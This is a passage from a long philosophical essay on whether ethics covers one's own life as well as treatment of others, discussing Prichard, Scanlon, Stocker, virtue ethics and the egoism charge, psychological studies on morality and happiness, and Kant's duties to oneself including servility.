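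The prince is a problem for anyone who thinks treating others decently is part of the answer to Socrates's question. Hurka (2011), in *Ronald Dworkin, Justice for Hedgehogs*, objects that Dworkin simply assumes moral choices count towards living well. We could instead say that the prince chose badly as a neighbour and well as the manager of his own life. Dworkin also argues that if my living well is objectively important, everyone else's must be as well, so I have to respect their lives too. Hurka replies that "objectively" has two meanings. A goal can be one that I ought to pursue whether or not I want to, and still be a goal for me alone, as in Aristotle, where each man's goal is his own happiness.

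Hurka's objection assumes that there are standards for how to live one's own life, but it shows that an advocate of the wide view cannot take harmony for granted. She can say that we should live honestly and also make something of our lives, but she may have to admit that an honest person sometimes does worse by the standards for her own life, and that answering Socrates's question then requires a hard choice.

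### Three cases

Nadia is a gifted pianist who drinks until she can no longer play. She has no dependants, debts, pupils or concert bookings. Tom promises to help a friend move house on Saturday and goes fishing instead. Ruth, an architect who loves her work, gives it up to run a shelter in a city where she knows nobody.

On the narrow view, only Tom does wrong. His friend had a claim to his help, and nobody could accept a principle that lets people break their promises whenever they would rather go fishing. Nadia breaks no rule about the treatment of others, since concertgoers had no claim to the performances they may miss. A defender of the narrow view can call her foolish or pity her, and can point out that the judgment would change if she had a child to feed. Ruth's act is supererogatory. Whether she was wise to give up architecture is a practical question for her, not a moral one, so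 long as she abandons nobody who depends on her.

An advocate of the wide view agrees about Tom, but can add that he is becoming someone his friends cannot rely on, which makes his own life worse as well as theirs. Williams would also ask why Tom broke the promise. A day's fishing does not outweigh it, though a great cause might have, even if Tom had no obligation to serve that cause.

The difference is greatest with Nadia. Aristotle would call her intemperate if she approves of her drinking and weak-willed if she drinks against her own judgment. Williams's list of the weaknesses and vices that people bring into ethical life includes self-indulgence and laziness, so he can criticise her without inventing a duty for her to break. Dworkin's complaint is the most direct: in a 2006 passage reproduced in the Oxford Philosophical Society's *Members’ Day* notes, he says it is bad when a life fails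 "and its potential is wasted".

But wasted talent alone cannot be the fault. If Nadia had given up the piano to grow vegetables because she cared more about them, her gift would also have gone to waste, yet under the principle of authenticity that choice would be hers. The drinking is different because she has not given up music for anything she thinks worth doing. And if the drinking is an illness that she fights without success, Dworkin can say that her life went badly although she lived well, since bad luck can spoil a person's life without any failure on their part.

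The wide view of ethics helps us think about Ruth's choice but settles little about it. Aristotle might say she gave up a lesser good for a nobler one, though he would also have to consider the fine work she will no longer do. Dworkin would ask whether the choice is really hers, or whether she gave in to guilt or to other people's idea of a worthwhile life. Williams would accept that she may feel she must go without thinking that other architects must do the same. But if she goes because she believes every important consideration is an obligation, and that she can't justify drawing houses while anyone lacks a bed, she has made the mistake he attributes to the morality system. These philosophers could disagree about whether Ruth should have stayed at her desk, but they would agree that the loss of her life's work bears on the answer and isn't merely a sacrifice her good deed required.

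### From living badly to wronging oneself

Suppose that Nadia lives worse than she should. To conclude that she wrongs herself, we would have to show that she breaks a duty, rather than merely living badly, and that she owes this duty to herself. The wide view of ethics doesn't establish either claim. Aristotle would criticize her for lacking a virtue and being a poor friend to herself, but he is wary even of the idea of self-friendship. He sets aside the question of whether a man can literally be his own friend, remarking that this seems possible only insofar as he is two or more.

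Williams declines to call Nadia's failure a breach of obligation. Dworkin speaks of a responsibility, but not one she owes to herself. In The New York Review of Books he compares it to our responsibility for anything valuable entrusted to our care. A museum keeper must protect a Greek vase because it is valuable, but he doesn't owe this to the vase. So both philosophers can consistently hold the wide view, judge that Nadia is living badly and deny that she wrongs herself.

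Williams's reason for rejecting such duties is narrower than his phrase suggests. The duties he called fraudulent are ones that people invent to excuse a free afternoon. A duty not to be servile wouldn't be an excuse, since it would give Peter something difficult to do, and Kant's duties to oneself aren't excuses either. Williams's general account, on which obligations exist so that people can rely on one another, makes it doubtful that a person needs even these duties to herself, but it doesn't rule them out. Nadia, for example, might benefit from a rule that let her rely on what she will do tomorrow night.

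### Does a wide ethics moralise everything?

If ethics covers the whole of a life, it seems to cover what we read, how long we sleep and whether we learn Italian. One attraction of the narrow view is that people who have paid their debts and hurt nobody are free of moral criticism in their private lives. The wide view may seem to open their private lives to that criticism.

The wide view need not lead to moralising, partly because moralising depends more on how people judge than on how much they judge. Someone who holds the narrow view but thinks we must give every spare hour to strangers in need will criticise more of how we spend our free time than Aristotle would. Advocates of the wide view can judge a life without accusing anyone. The judgment that Nadia is wasting her life, like the judgment that a novel gets worse in its second half, can be true even if nobody is entitled to an apology.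 Williams insisted that blame is only one of many reactions to people's failings, along with anger, regret and correction, and that not everyone is in a position to express every complaint. He thought the morality system hides this, as if anyone were entitled to blame a wrongdoer. He also objected to what he called preaching, which Queloz explains as telling someone he is wrong without trying to understand how he came to be wrong.

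This reply is good but limited, because people do not always hear the difference. Tom can settle the matter by apologising to his friend. A woman who learns that her friends think she has wasted twenty years may find this much harder to bear than an accusation, because it concerns her whole life and she can't make amends to anyone. The reply also suits Aristotle and Williams better than Dworkin, whose talk of failed responsibilities comes close to an accusation. His principle of authenticity softens this by leaving Nadia to decide what counts as success. But if she has failed by her own standard too, it will be hard for anyone to agree with her aloud without seeming to blame her.

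## Do the two views give different reasons for acting well?

On both views, Tom did wrong when he broke his promise and went fishing. Now suppose he keeps his promise to spend Saturday helping Joan move house. To do so, he gives up a place on a boat that sails that day, which he has waited all year for. On both views he does what he should, but they may still differ about why he should do it, and so about what a good person in his position would be thinking.

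### Attraction and command

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw this kind of difference between ancient and modern moralists. Modern English moralists usually call good conduct "right", which implies that reason commands it. The Greeks treated virtuous conduct as one kind of good thing, and so presented the moral ideal as "attractive rather than imperative". Sidgwick thought the Stoics fell between the two, because they believed in a natural law.

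He thought this difference, though it seemed merely verbal, changed the questions philosophers asked. Modern philosophers ask what duty is and what it is based on, while the Greeks asked which of the things people think good really are good, and how virtue compares with the others. If Tom judges that it is right to help Joan, he has already judged that he must. If he judges only that helping her would be good, he still needs a standard for comparing it with other good things, such as a day at sea, before he knows whether to do it.

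Sidgwick's contrast between what commands us and what attracts us differs from the contrast between the narrow and wide views. Kant's duties to oneself are commands even though they concern the agent's own life, and someone who thinks morality is only about other people may still find kindness attractive. But Sidgwick's contrast helps explain why people are suspicious of the wide view. If Tom helps Joan because he is drawn to a certain kind of life, his reason seems to be about himself.

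### Prichard's objection

H. A. Prichard's *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912) describes someone who has always accepted his obligations but begins to find them irksome. He wonders whether he would be justified in simply trying to have a good time, and he wants proof that he really has these obligations. According to Prichard, philosophers from Plato to Mill tried to give him that proof by showing that doing his duty would make him happy.

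Suppose Tom has these doubts on Friday night, and a friend tells him that people who keep their word are better liked and sleep more soundly. Tom believes this and goes to Joan's. Prichard would say that the friend has not answered Tom's question. When we ask why we should take a medicine, it is enough to learn that it will cure us, because we want to get well. Tom has likewise learned that helping Joan will get him something he wants. But as Prichard says of our engagements, this answer "only makes us want to keep them", and it doesn't show Tom that he ought to. If he discovered that he would sleep just as well after a day's fishing, this reason for going would disappear, but Joan would still be expecting him.

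The friend might say instead that helping Joan is appealing in itself. Prichard's example of an appealing activity is golf. Realising that he would enjoy a game gives someone a reason to want to play, but not an obligation to. This is a problem for Sidgwick's attractive ideal. A man who helps Joan because he admires loyalty has a nobler motive than the golfer, but Prichard could still say that the man has only explained why he wants to help.

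Prichard also rejected the idea that we ought to do something because it is good, whether or not it makes us happy. We don't think we ought to pay a debt because it is good for the creditor to be comfortable, and the just way to settle a dispute may not be the one that does most good. He also argued that the goodness of the act itself can't be the reason, because that goodness depends on the motive. If the motive is a sense of duty, the agent must already think he has a duty, so the goodness of the act can't explain the duty. If the motive is a desire, such as affection, it might lead someone to do a thing without his having a duty to do it.

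Prichard concluded that obligations need no proof. Once Tom has the facts clear, including that he gave his word, he can see directly that he ought to go, much as he can see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. If he seriously doubts it, he should imagine the situation more fully.

This is a strong argument against anyone who tries to persuade Tom to keep his promise by pointing to the benefits. It is less effective against Dworkin, who thought it important to live well whether or not one wants to. But even Dworkin's account seems to emphasize the wrong thing if the reason to help Joan is that Tom's life will go better as a performance. Prichard's own view also has a weakness, since Tom asked a sincere question and learns only that he should look again.

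Prichard thought we have an obligation to overcome our own timidity and greed, and that this obligation involves no relation to other people. It falls to us because nobody else can directly change our characters. So he was not defending the narrow view when he objected to proving duties by appeal to happiness.

### Being able to justify oneself

Scanlon discusses Prichard's problem in *What We Owe to Each Other*. If we ask why we should care about doing wrong, one answer is "because it is wrong", which doesn't explain anything. Another is that doing wrong will make us worse off, which seems to be the wrong kind of reason. Scanlon looks for an answer that explains why morality matters without appealing to a reward for acting well.

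Scanlon compares morality with friendship. If someone asks why they should be loyal to their friends, it is better to describe what is worth having in a friendship, which includes loyalty. It would be strange to mention favours such as lifts to the airport, and unhelpful to repeat that friends must be loyal. He thinks something similar is true of our relations with people in general, where being able to justify ourselves to one another is what is worth having.

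On this account, if Tom thinks of going fishing, he should ask what he could say to Joan, who has hired a van and turned down other help because she was relying on him. He could say he had been looking forward to the trip, but she would have no reason to accept this as an excuse. That should move him even if she is too polite to complain. He wants his conduct to be justifiable to her, rather than to avoid her anger or keep his reputation. A clever lie might do both of those, but it couldn't justify his conduct.

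Scanlon's account combines the two sides of Sidgwick's contrast. Living on justifiable terms with others is an attractive ideal, but someone who accepts it must do some things whether or not he feels like doing them. One could object that Tom is still thinking about himself, because he cares about whether *he* can justify his conduct. But he can only find out by considering Joan's reasons, and if they are good enough he must give up the boat. The objection is more serious if Tom thinks only about justification, since Joan might prefer him to come because she needs help and he is fond of her. Scanlon can allow Tom to act for these reasons, because a person who cares about justification need not think about it every time he helps someone.

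### The friend at the hospital

Michael Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, argued that a morally impeccable motive can still spoil what a person does. In his example, you are in hospital, bored and recovering slowly, when Smith comes across town to see you again. You tell him what a good friend he is, and he protests that he is only doing his duty. You take this for modesty at first, but as you talk it becomes clear that he means it. He came because he thought he ought to, or perhaps because he could think of no one easier to cheer up, and not because he likes you or because you are friends.

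Most patients would be disappointed. Smith has given up his afternoon and has not lied, but he treats the patient as an occasion for doing his duty, and any other patient in the same condition would have served as well. Stocker concluded that someone who lives by a modern ethical theory will miss goods such as friendship if he acts on the theory's reasons. If he acts from affection instead, what moves him will differ from what is valuable according to his theory. Stocker called this split "schizophrenia", using the word loosely. In its obituary of Stocker, the Australian Academy of the Humanities explains his conclusion as the claim that one can't have friendships while living by a utilitarian or Kantian theory.

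The hospital case shows that a sense of duty is not always enough, but not that it is a bad motive. Another visitor might love the patient but be exhausted after a week of night shifts and would rather sleep. He goes to the hospital anyway because he thinks he owes it to his friend. Few patients would be offended. His sense of duty helps him act on his affection when he is tired, whereas Smith has no affection to act on. Prichard had already said that a doctor may treat patients out of interest in them, duty or both, and that the best acts combine the two.

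The case also has less force where people are not friends. If Ben pays Ana her five dollars purely because he owes her the money, she has no reason to feel hurt. Prichard says that someone who pays his bills for fear of the county court still does what he ought, though not as he ought. An advocate of the narrow view can use this distinction to say that Tom morally ought to turn up at Joan's but may do so out of fondness. Stocker's argument is a problem only for someone who adds that duty ought to be Tom's sole motive.

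The case of Smith's visit does not by itself support the wide view. If Smith had said, "I came because visiting the sick is part of a flourishing life," the patient would have been at least as disappointed, and might have preferred the visitor who came from duty.

### The charge of self-centredness

Thomas Hurka turned this suspicion into a general argument against ethical theories based on flourishing. Annas (2008), in *Virtue ethics and the charge of egoism*, sets out the argument and replies to it. According to the theories Hurka has in mind, a person's ultimate reason to act rightly is that it will help her flourish. If she believes this and acts on it, she helps other people mainly out of a desire for her own flourishing. Hurka thinks this is self-indulgent and that a virtuous person would not be moved this way. The theory could avoid the problem only by requiring her not to think about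 the reasons it gives her, which would make it what Derek Parfit called "self-effacing". It would then have the split that Stocker complained of.

Hurka finds the motive wrong because of his own view of virtue. In *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* (2010), he argues that a benevolent person wants another's pleasure for its own sake and a compassionate person is pained by another's pain. If Tom is kind, he wants Joan to be settled in her new flat, and the thought of his own flourishing adds nothing to his kindness. Um (2023) explains that critics make the same objection to versions of virtue ethics that do not make flourishing the goal. Someone who helps Joan in order to express his loyalty is still thinking chiefly about his own acting virtuously.

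Julia Annas replies that Hurka misunderstands what flourishing is. In her view a flourishing life is an active life lived virtuously, so someone who aims to flourish aims to be fair, generous and brave. Being kind in order to flourish would be selfish if flourishing were something separate from virtue, like wealth. But generosity is a disposition to care about what other people need. If Tom helps Joan partly for the sake of his own flourishing, he isn't acting generously, so he isn't living the life that Annas recommends.

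She admits that thoughts of virtue and flourishing drop out of a good person's mind, but thinks this is harmless. A beginner at the piano has to think about where to put her fingers, while an expert just plays, though she can still explain what she is doing when she teaches. Similarly, a child may need to ask what a brave person would do, but a brave adult sees that someone is in danger and goes to help. If a child asks him why bravery matters, he can explain how it fits into a good life. He hasn't hidden this explanation from himself, so he isn't divided, as he would be if he had to forget his real reasons in order to act well.

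In *The Self-Absorption Objection and Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*, D'Souza (2018) thinks that this answers only half of the charge. Replying to a later version of Annas's argument, he distinguishes what moves a person at the moment of acting from the deeper motive that explains why she became virtuous and chooses to stay so. Tom may think only of Joan while he carries her boxes. But if we keep asking why he tries to be a loyal person, the final answer on Annas's theory seems to be his own flourishing. D'Souza sees no reason why a motive that would be objectionable at the moment of acting should be acceptable as a deeper motive.

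Annas also says that Tom aims at living *his* life well because it is the only life he can live. D'Souza replies that a person can live only his own life and still devote it to the good of others, even at the expense of his own good. He thinks virtue ethicists should stop insisting that a good person arranges her life around what is ultimately good for her. She could pursue what is good simply because it is good.

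Whether D'Souza is right about Tom depends on what Tom would do if he came to believe that loyalty was bad for him. If he would leave Joan to carry her own boxes, his concern for her was conditional on his own good, and D'Souza is right. If he would still help her, his own flourishing was not his ultimate reason, even if he believed that loyal people live better. Similarly, a parent can know that raising children has enriched her life without having raised them for that reason.

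Annas could say the test is unfair, because on her account disloyalty can't help Tom to flourish. But then flourishing doesn't give him a separate reason to be loyal. She accepts that someone who cares mostly about money will reject her account of a flourishing life, and that she can't change his mind by appealing to an agreed idea of success. So she shows that people can believe virtue is good for them without being selfish, but to do this she gives up the hope of settling Tom's doubts on Friday night by telling him what he will gain. His reason to go to Joan's is that she is relying on him, which is the reason an advocate of the narrow view would give. The wide view adds an account of why it is good to be someone who responds to that reason, and of how much room that reason should leave for fishing.

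The philosopher Christopher Toner defines egoism as the systematic pursuit of one's own welfare. By that definition, this version of the wide view is not egoism, but some other versions are. Annas herself thinks that Epicurus, who held that we flourish by getting pleasure, is open to the charge of egoism, since a person can seek her own pleasure at other people's expense.

### Are good people happier?

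Annas's kind of flourishing is not a feeling, so we can't measure it by asking people how happy they are. But many people who wonder whether being good benefits them are thinking of ordinary happiness, and psychologists have begun to study whether good people have more of it. Sun, Wu and Goodwin (2025), in *Are moral people happier?*, compared people's reports of their own well-being with other people's judgments of their character. Jessie Sun explains in Psyche's *Are morally good people any happier or sadder than others?* that they used other people's judgments because they doubted people would be candid about their own morals. They first asked Americans which personality traits were most relevant to morality, and the answers included compassion, respectfulness, honesty, fairness, loyalty and dependability.

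In the first study, two samples of 221 and 286 American undergraduates rated their own happiness and sense of meaning in life, while friends, relatives and partners rated the students' character. In the second, 711 Chinese employees rated their co-workers' character and their own well-being. In the third, to find people at the moral extremes, the researchers asked Americans to name the most moral, least moral and morally average people they knew. They recruited 281 of those people, who reported on their own well-being and named further acquaintances to rate them.

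People with better reputations generally reported more happiness and more meaning in life. The pattern mostly held when the researchers controlled for religiosity, other demographic differences and how much the raters liked the person. The last control matters because we tend to think well of people we like, and cheerful people are easy to like. But among the students, Sun reports a link with happiness in only one of the two samples, though the link with meaning was more consistent.

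Other research suggests that the benefits may be modest and may depend on how researchers measure character. *Prospective associations between strengths of moral character and health* followed 1,209 employees of a large American company, combining survey answers with medical insurance claims. People who lived by high moral standards had 21 to 51 per cent lower odds of depression, depending on the measure of character. But the links with self-reported mental health were small, with coefficients between 0.048 and 0.118. On the usual standardised scale, even the largest coefficient means that a character score one standard deviation higher goes with self-reported mental health only about a tenth of a standard deviation better.

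In *What is the moral person like?*, Pringle, Sun and Carlson studied 458 people in two samples. They separated the view of a person's moral character that the person and his acquaintances share from the views that only one side holds. According to PsyPost's *Moral character is shaped by self-view, reputation, and shared perceptions*, people whom both they themselves and their acquaintances considered moral behaved more generously in an economic game, and others respected them more. They did not clearly have greater well-being.

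None of these studies shows that becoming a better person would make someone happier. Sun notes that the influence could run the other way, because unhappy people may be too preoccupied with their own troubles to think about anyone else's. The study of employees followed people over time, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule out a third factor, such as a secure childhood, that encourages both good character and good health. Ratings by acquaintances also leave out much of ethics. Friends will still rate a man highly if he is kind and honest with everyone he knows but indifferent to people starving in another country. The traits in Sun's measure also mostly concern how people treat others, so we can learn little from the results about whether Nadia would be happier if she stopped drinking.

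The studies provide even less evidence about motive. The raters could see that someone was dependable, but not always why. Tom would get the same rating for turning up at Joan's whether he came out of fondness, duty or a belief that dependable people are happier. Sun suggests that moral people may be happier partly because they have better relationships. If so, a person who is good for the sake of happiness may miss some of it. The patient, for example, will probably stop thinking of Smith as a friend once Smith has explained his motive. But this is speculation, and it assumes that people can tell what someone's motives are.

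Kara-Yakoubian (2023), in *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral*, reports that Sun and colleagues ran two large studies, the first with 954 participants, on how and why people would like to become more moral. Participants wanted to change mainly for their own sake. This does not clearly support D'Souza's worry that concern for oneself lies behind other people's virtue as well as Aristotle's, because the participants were explaining why they wanted to change, not why they keep their promises. A person may want to be more patient for his own sake and then, when his daughter is slow to tie her shoes, be patient for hers. And if most people did keep their promises for their own sake, that would not settle whether this is the reason they ought to have.

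## What have philosophers said we owe ourselves, and why?

Most of the people who told Sun's team they wanted to become more moral wanted this for their own sake. Kant would have approved of their aim but not their reason, because he thought we each have a duty to ourselves to improve our character whether or not it makes us happier. This is one of a long list of duties to oneself in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Most later writers on the subject either revise Kant's list or look for a better justification for something like it.

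### Kant's list

Some of the duties are strict and rule out certain kinds of act. A person must not kill or maim himself, misuse his sexual powers, or stupefy himself with drink, drugs or food. He must not lie, hoard money or be servile. The looser duties are to develop his talents and his moral character, and he may judge for himself how and how far to do so.

Kant objected to drunkenness because a drunk person cannot use his reason. He thought that if the objection were about health, sobriety would only be a matter of prudence. Timmermann cites an example from Kant's lectures, in which Kant condemns even a drunkard who harms nobody else and has too strong a constitution to harm himself. On this view, Nadia's drinking would be wrong even if it had not affected her piano playing. Kant was less sure about moderate drinking, and wondered whether wine might be excusable up to the edge of intoxication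 because it makes people talk more openly.

Kant thought that a liar wrongs himself, even if the lie is good-natured and hurts nobody, because he uses himself as a mere speaking instrument, cut off from what he thinks. A person can also lie to himself, as in Kant's example of a man who finds no belief in God in himself but tells himself that he believes, since this can do no harm and might win him some favour. Kant admitted that it is hard to explain how self-deception is possible, because deceiving someone seems to require a second person.

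The miser on Kant's list piles up money and denies himself the ordinary comforts it could buy, so that he serves his money instead of using it. Kant distinguishes him from the man who grabs more than his share. The servile man gives up his standing to other people. "Do not suffer your rights to be trampled underfoot by others with impunity," Kant writes. He also warns against flattery, begging, debts one may be unable to pay, and favours one could do without, and adds that anyone who makes himself a worm cannot complain when people step on him. This is harsh on Peter, who has good grounds for complaint against the men at the club even if he has encouraged them, and harsher on beggars, who may have no choice.

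Some of the duties on the list are owed to oneself but concern something else. Kant thought that we could have duties only to persons, so a man who beats his horse wrongs himself rather than the horse, because cruelty dulls the compassion he needs in dealing with other people. Even gratitude to an old dog for its long service is, strictly speaking, something he owes himself. The nurse's case was the reverse, since she owed her patients a duty about her own body. Few people now accept Kant's account of cruelty, because it leaves out the animal's pain.

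The looser duties allow much freedom. Kant, in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, a translation of the introduction to the part of the book on virtue, says that no principle of reason fixes how far we must go in developing our abilities. Whether to take up a trade or a learned profession depends on the kind of life a person wants and what he is good at. Nadia could give up the piano to grow vegetables without failing in this duty, as long as she did not neglect all her abilities. The duty to improve one's character, which is a duty to do what is right because it is right, is also loose, because nobody can be certain of his own motives, even in a single case. Kant remarks that many people who have led long and blameless lives may have been lucky enough to escape temptation.

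Kant nevertheless calls self-knowledge the first command of all duties to oneself. He means that we should examine whether our hearts are good and our motives pure, not that we should learn our personality type or discover hidden talents. As Muñoz reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Owen Ware finds this puzzling, since Kant seems to command us to know something he thinks we cannot know. One answer is that we can have a duty to look even if we can't be sure of what we find. Kant thought the search itself keeps us from despising ourselves as human beings, because only a creature capable of goodness could be disappointed in itself. He thought it also keeps us from treating good wishes as proof of a good heart. For example, a man who has told himself for three years that he will visit his lonely uncle may find, if he examines himself honestly, that he does not intend to go.

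Jordan MacKenzie defends a duty of self-knowledge without relying on Kant's interest in moral purity. She argues that a person owes herself respect and cannot respect someone she knows nothing about, and that a person is valuable and therefore worth getting to know. Both reasons apply to other people too, which is an advantage if duties to oneself are supposed to resemble duties to others, but they don't explain why self-knowledge should come first.

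### The worth of a rational being

Kant thought the duties on his list all rest on human dignity. As animals, he says, human beings have an ordinary value, like other products of the earth. But as persons, who can recognise moral reasons and act on them, they have dignity, a worth above any price. Other people must therefore treat a person as an end in himself and not merely as a means to their ends. Since a person's worth does not depend on who is dealing with him, he must treat himself in the same way.

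The best argument for Kant's position needs no special theory of the self. If Ben may not use Ana as a mere tool because she is a rational being, he may not use himself that way either, because he is a rational being too. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to say either that Ana's dignity is not what makes it wrong to use her, or that Ben's consent makes a difference when he uses himself. Many critics choose the second answer. Kant himself saw the difficulty that a person who owes himself a duty would seem able to release himself from it.

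Even if we accept the argument, it is not obvious what respect for a rational being requires. Respecting a friend may mean protecting her ability to think and choose, or it may mean accepting what she chooses. Usually these go together, but Kant's treatment of suicide depends on separating them. The Stoics thought that a wise man might leave life calmly, as he would leave a smoky room. Kant replied that a man's strength to face death without fear is itself a reason not to destroy himself, and that doing so would remove morality from the world as far as he can. This gives great weight to preserving the rational being and very little to what he has decided. In the debate Muñoz describes, J. David Velleman takes a broadly Kantian line on this point and Frances Kamm opposes it.

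Kant raised some cases without settling them. He asked whether a man who had caught rabies did wrong by killing himself for fear of hurting others in his madness. He also asked whether smallpox inoculation was permissible, since in his day it risked the patient's life in order to protect it.

Timmermann finds a second argument in Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Under Kant's supreme moral principle, the categorical imperative, we must act only on principles that we could will as universal laws. We usually test a principle by imagining that everyone acts on it. Timmermann thinks that for duties to oneself we should imagine acting on it at all times. A smoker can reason that the pleasure of this cigarette outweighs its tiny risk to his health. But the same reasoning applies to every cigarette, and he cannot will always to act on it, because he would lose more pleasure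 than he gained. Someone who puts off practising his talents until tomorrow makes the same mistake.

The argument explains why "just this once" is a suspect excuse, but it is less clear that it shows a moral fault. The smoker's principle fails because it does him more harm than good, and that looks like a failure of prudence. He could also adopt a principle that passes the test, such as smoking one cigar at Christmas. So Timmermann's reading can show that a person is being inconsistent, but to show that he wrongs himself we still need the claim about his dignity.

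### Teeth, hair and natural purposes

Dignity does not explain everything on Kant's list. He says that a man commits partial self-murder if he sells or gives away a tooth for transplant into another person's jaw, or has himself castrated to make an easier living as a singer. Kant allows a surgeon to remove a diseased limb that threatens the patient's life. He also allows people to cut their hair, because it is not an organ, but he thinks that selling it is "not entirely free from blame".

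A person with thirty-one teeth can reason as well as a person with thirty-two, so it is hard to see how selling a tooth could damage his rational nature. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Muñoz concludes that Kant is relying on natural teleology, the idea that parts of the body have purposes fixed by nature, which we may not override except to correct a defect. Muñoz asks why, if selling hair is dubious, selling labour is not. A nurse who takes caffeine pills to get through a night shift in a pandemic also uses her body unnaturally for pay. It is also not clear why cutting one's hair for money is worse than cutting it for looks. Even more strangely, Kant's rule about teeth would seem to condemn a woman who gives a kidney to her brother, though most of us admire her.

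The same idea lies behind Kant's sexual rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant on What We Owe to Ourselves* quotes his claim that sex between people of the same sex wrongs the humanity in one's own person, without exception. He gives no weight to the consent of the two adults. He concedes that it is not easy to prove by reason that masturbation violates a duty to oneself. His best argument is that the person uses himself merely as a means to satisfy an animal drive, but this would equally condemn eating a second slice of cake purely because it tastes good. He even appeals to nature in the case of lying, which he thinks goes against the purpose of our power of speech.

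Timmermann recommends dropping the examples that rest on eighteenth-century prejudice, and points out that they do not count against duties to oneself as such, any more than bad laws count against law. He is right, but dropping them removes much of the list. The duties that survive best are those whose violation damages or denies a person's ability to think and act for himself. They include the duties not to drink oneself senseless, not to deceive oneself about one's own conduct, not to neglect all one's talents and not to grovel.

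### Would there be any duties at all?

Timmermann also examines Kant's claim that if there were no duties to oneself, there would be no duties at all. Kant argues that I can recognise an obligation to someone else only if I also put myself under that obligation, because the moral law that binds me comes from my own reason. Marcus Singer called this argument a "blatant non-sequitur", and even sympathetic readers disagree about what it means.

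On the simplest reading, every duty I have is a duty to myself because it is mine. Timmermann rejects this because it resembles the argument that all my actions are selfish because they are mine. Another reading is that we should fulfil our duties to ourselves before attending to other people. But it would be odd to have to refrain from suicide before refraining from theft, since a person can refrain from both at once. A more practical suggestion is that nobody can be relied on to treat others well without some self-discipline. For example, Ben will not repay Ana if he spends his wages on drink every Friday. The general point is true and important, but it makes Ben's sobriety a means of doing his duty to Ana, and does not show that he owes it to himself to stay sober.

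Some readers appeal instead to autonomy, Kant's idea that a moral agent is bound only by laws that his own reason gives him. Timmermann thinks this is close to the truth, but that autonomy cannot simply be the same thing as a duty to oneself, because it is also the source of our duties to others. His own reading starts from the difference between doing the right thing and doing it for the right reason. A customer has a right to the correct change, but he cannot demand that the shopkeeper give it out of honesty rather than fear for his reputation, and no court could enforce such a demand. If the shopkeeper nevertheless ought to act honestly for its own sake, Timmermann argues, he owes this to his own reason, which gives him the moral law. So every moral duty to another person includes a duty to oneself to do it for moral reasons.

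Andrews Reath, another interpreter of Kant, calls the idea that all duties might be duties to oneself "clearly wrong". A good reason to doubt it is that it relies on the assumption, which Timmermann attributes to Kant, that we owe a duty to whoever makes the law. Someone who steals a bicycle breaks a law that Parliament made, but he wrongs the bicycle's owner, not the members of Parliament. Similarly, even if Ben's own reason tells him to pay Ana, he may owe a duty only to Ana.

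If Timmermann is right, Ben has a duty to himself whenever he has a duty to Ana, but it doesn't follow that Peter owes it to himself to leave the club or that Nadia owes it to herself to stop drinking. Timmermann accepts that the argument would establish at most this inner side of duty, and that it assumes we have binding duties to others. Anyone defending particular duties to oneself has to argue for them separately. Timmermann's own candidate is the duty not to be servile. We think it bad to grovel even when it benefits us and even when nobody else suffers, we usually count it as a moral failing, and nobody could suspect the duty of being an excuse for avoiding harder ones.

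### Three servile people

Thomas Hill's essay "Servility and Self-Respect", from the early 1970s, is the best-known attempt to explain what is wrong with servility. Hill describes three characters, whom Muñoz summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The Uncle Tom, named after the character in Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel, is a Black man who defers to white people and shows contempt for Black people. The Self-Deprecator is so ashamed of himself that he is content to be a tool for others. The Deferential Wife is "utterly devoted to serving her husband" because she believes a woman's proper role is to serve her family.

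None of them need be unhappy, and the people around them may benefit. Hill objects that they misunderstand their rights, like a wife who thinks she may not say no, or undervalue them, and this may also apply to Peter. His objection explains why deference is not always servile. A waiter who chooses to smile at an insolent customer because he needs the job knows that the customer has no right to insult him, whereas the Self-Deprecator smiles because he thinks he deserves the insults.

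Hill's account keeps Kant's idea that persons have equal standing but drops his appeal to natural purposes. It also shows why happiness does not settle the matter, since a person can be content with a false view of her own worth. But several philosophers, including Marcia Baron, Marilyn Friedman and Anita Superson, have disputed his account of the Deferential Wife. She is a hard case because many wives and husbands put their families first out of love, without supposing that they have no right to do otherwise, and their lives might look just like hers from the outside. If the difference lies entirely in what she believes, we could not tell that she was servile by watching how she behaves.

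If she does hold the belief Hill describes, it is unclear that she is the one to blame, since other people taught it to her and benefit from it. One could say that she has a duty to value her rights but a good excuse for failing in it. That reply is reasonable, but it makes calling her servile seem more like describing an injury done to her than accusing her of something. One could also argue that her worst fault is giving up her own moral judgment. If she defers to her husband about everything, she will presumably defer to him about whether to cheat the neighbours. This may be a worse failing than neglecting her rights, but it is partly a failing towards the neighbours.

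Philosophers also disagree about who is wronged when people put up with oppression. Carol Hay argues that a woman owes it to herself to resist her own oppression, whereas Joan Straumanis argued that she owes it to other women. The two duties may require the same protest, but only Hay's would remain if no other woman would ever be affected by what she does. Bernard Boxill asks what self-respect requires when someone has already suffered a wrong and there is no hope of putting it right. Booker T. Washington thought it servile for Black Americans to appeal for sympathy when they could wait and solve the problem by their own efforts. Boxill sides with W. E. B. Du Bois, who thought that they should protest because protest expresses self-respect. On Boxill's view, Peter might owe it to himself to object even if he knew that the men would only laugh.

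### Is there a duty to be happy?

Neither Kant nor Hill tells Peter to do what would make him happiest, and Kant thought that this could not be a duty. He held that everyone has a duty to adopt two goals, their own perfection and the happiness of others, and that we cannot swap them. I cannot make another person perfect, because his perfection consists in setting his own goals by his own idea of duty. I cannot have a duty to seek my own happiness, because a duty constrains me to adopt a goal reluctantly, and I inevitably want my own happiness already.

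Kant accepted that pain and poverty can tempt people to do wrong, so a man may have a duty to earn a decent living. But that duty is meant to protect his morals, and his comfort is only a means to that end. A rich man who could not be tempted would not have this reason to look after himself.

Kant's argument from reluctance is weak. Most parents want to feed their children, yet nobody thinks this cancels their duty to do so. Kant could reply that some parents lack this desire, whereas everyone wants to be happy. But even if everyone does, in a general way, people may still put off seeing a doctor about a lump, stay for years in jobs that make them ill, or believe they deserve no better. A duty could be useful to them because they lack the will to act on their desire for happiness. Samuel Kahn has argued that, by his own principles, Kant should have recognised a duty to promote one's own happiness.

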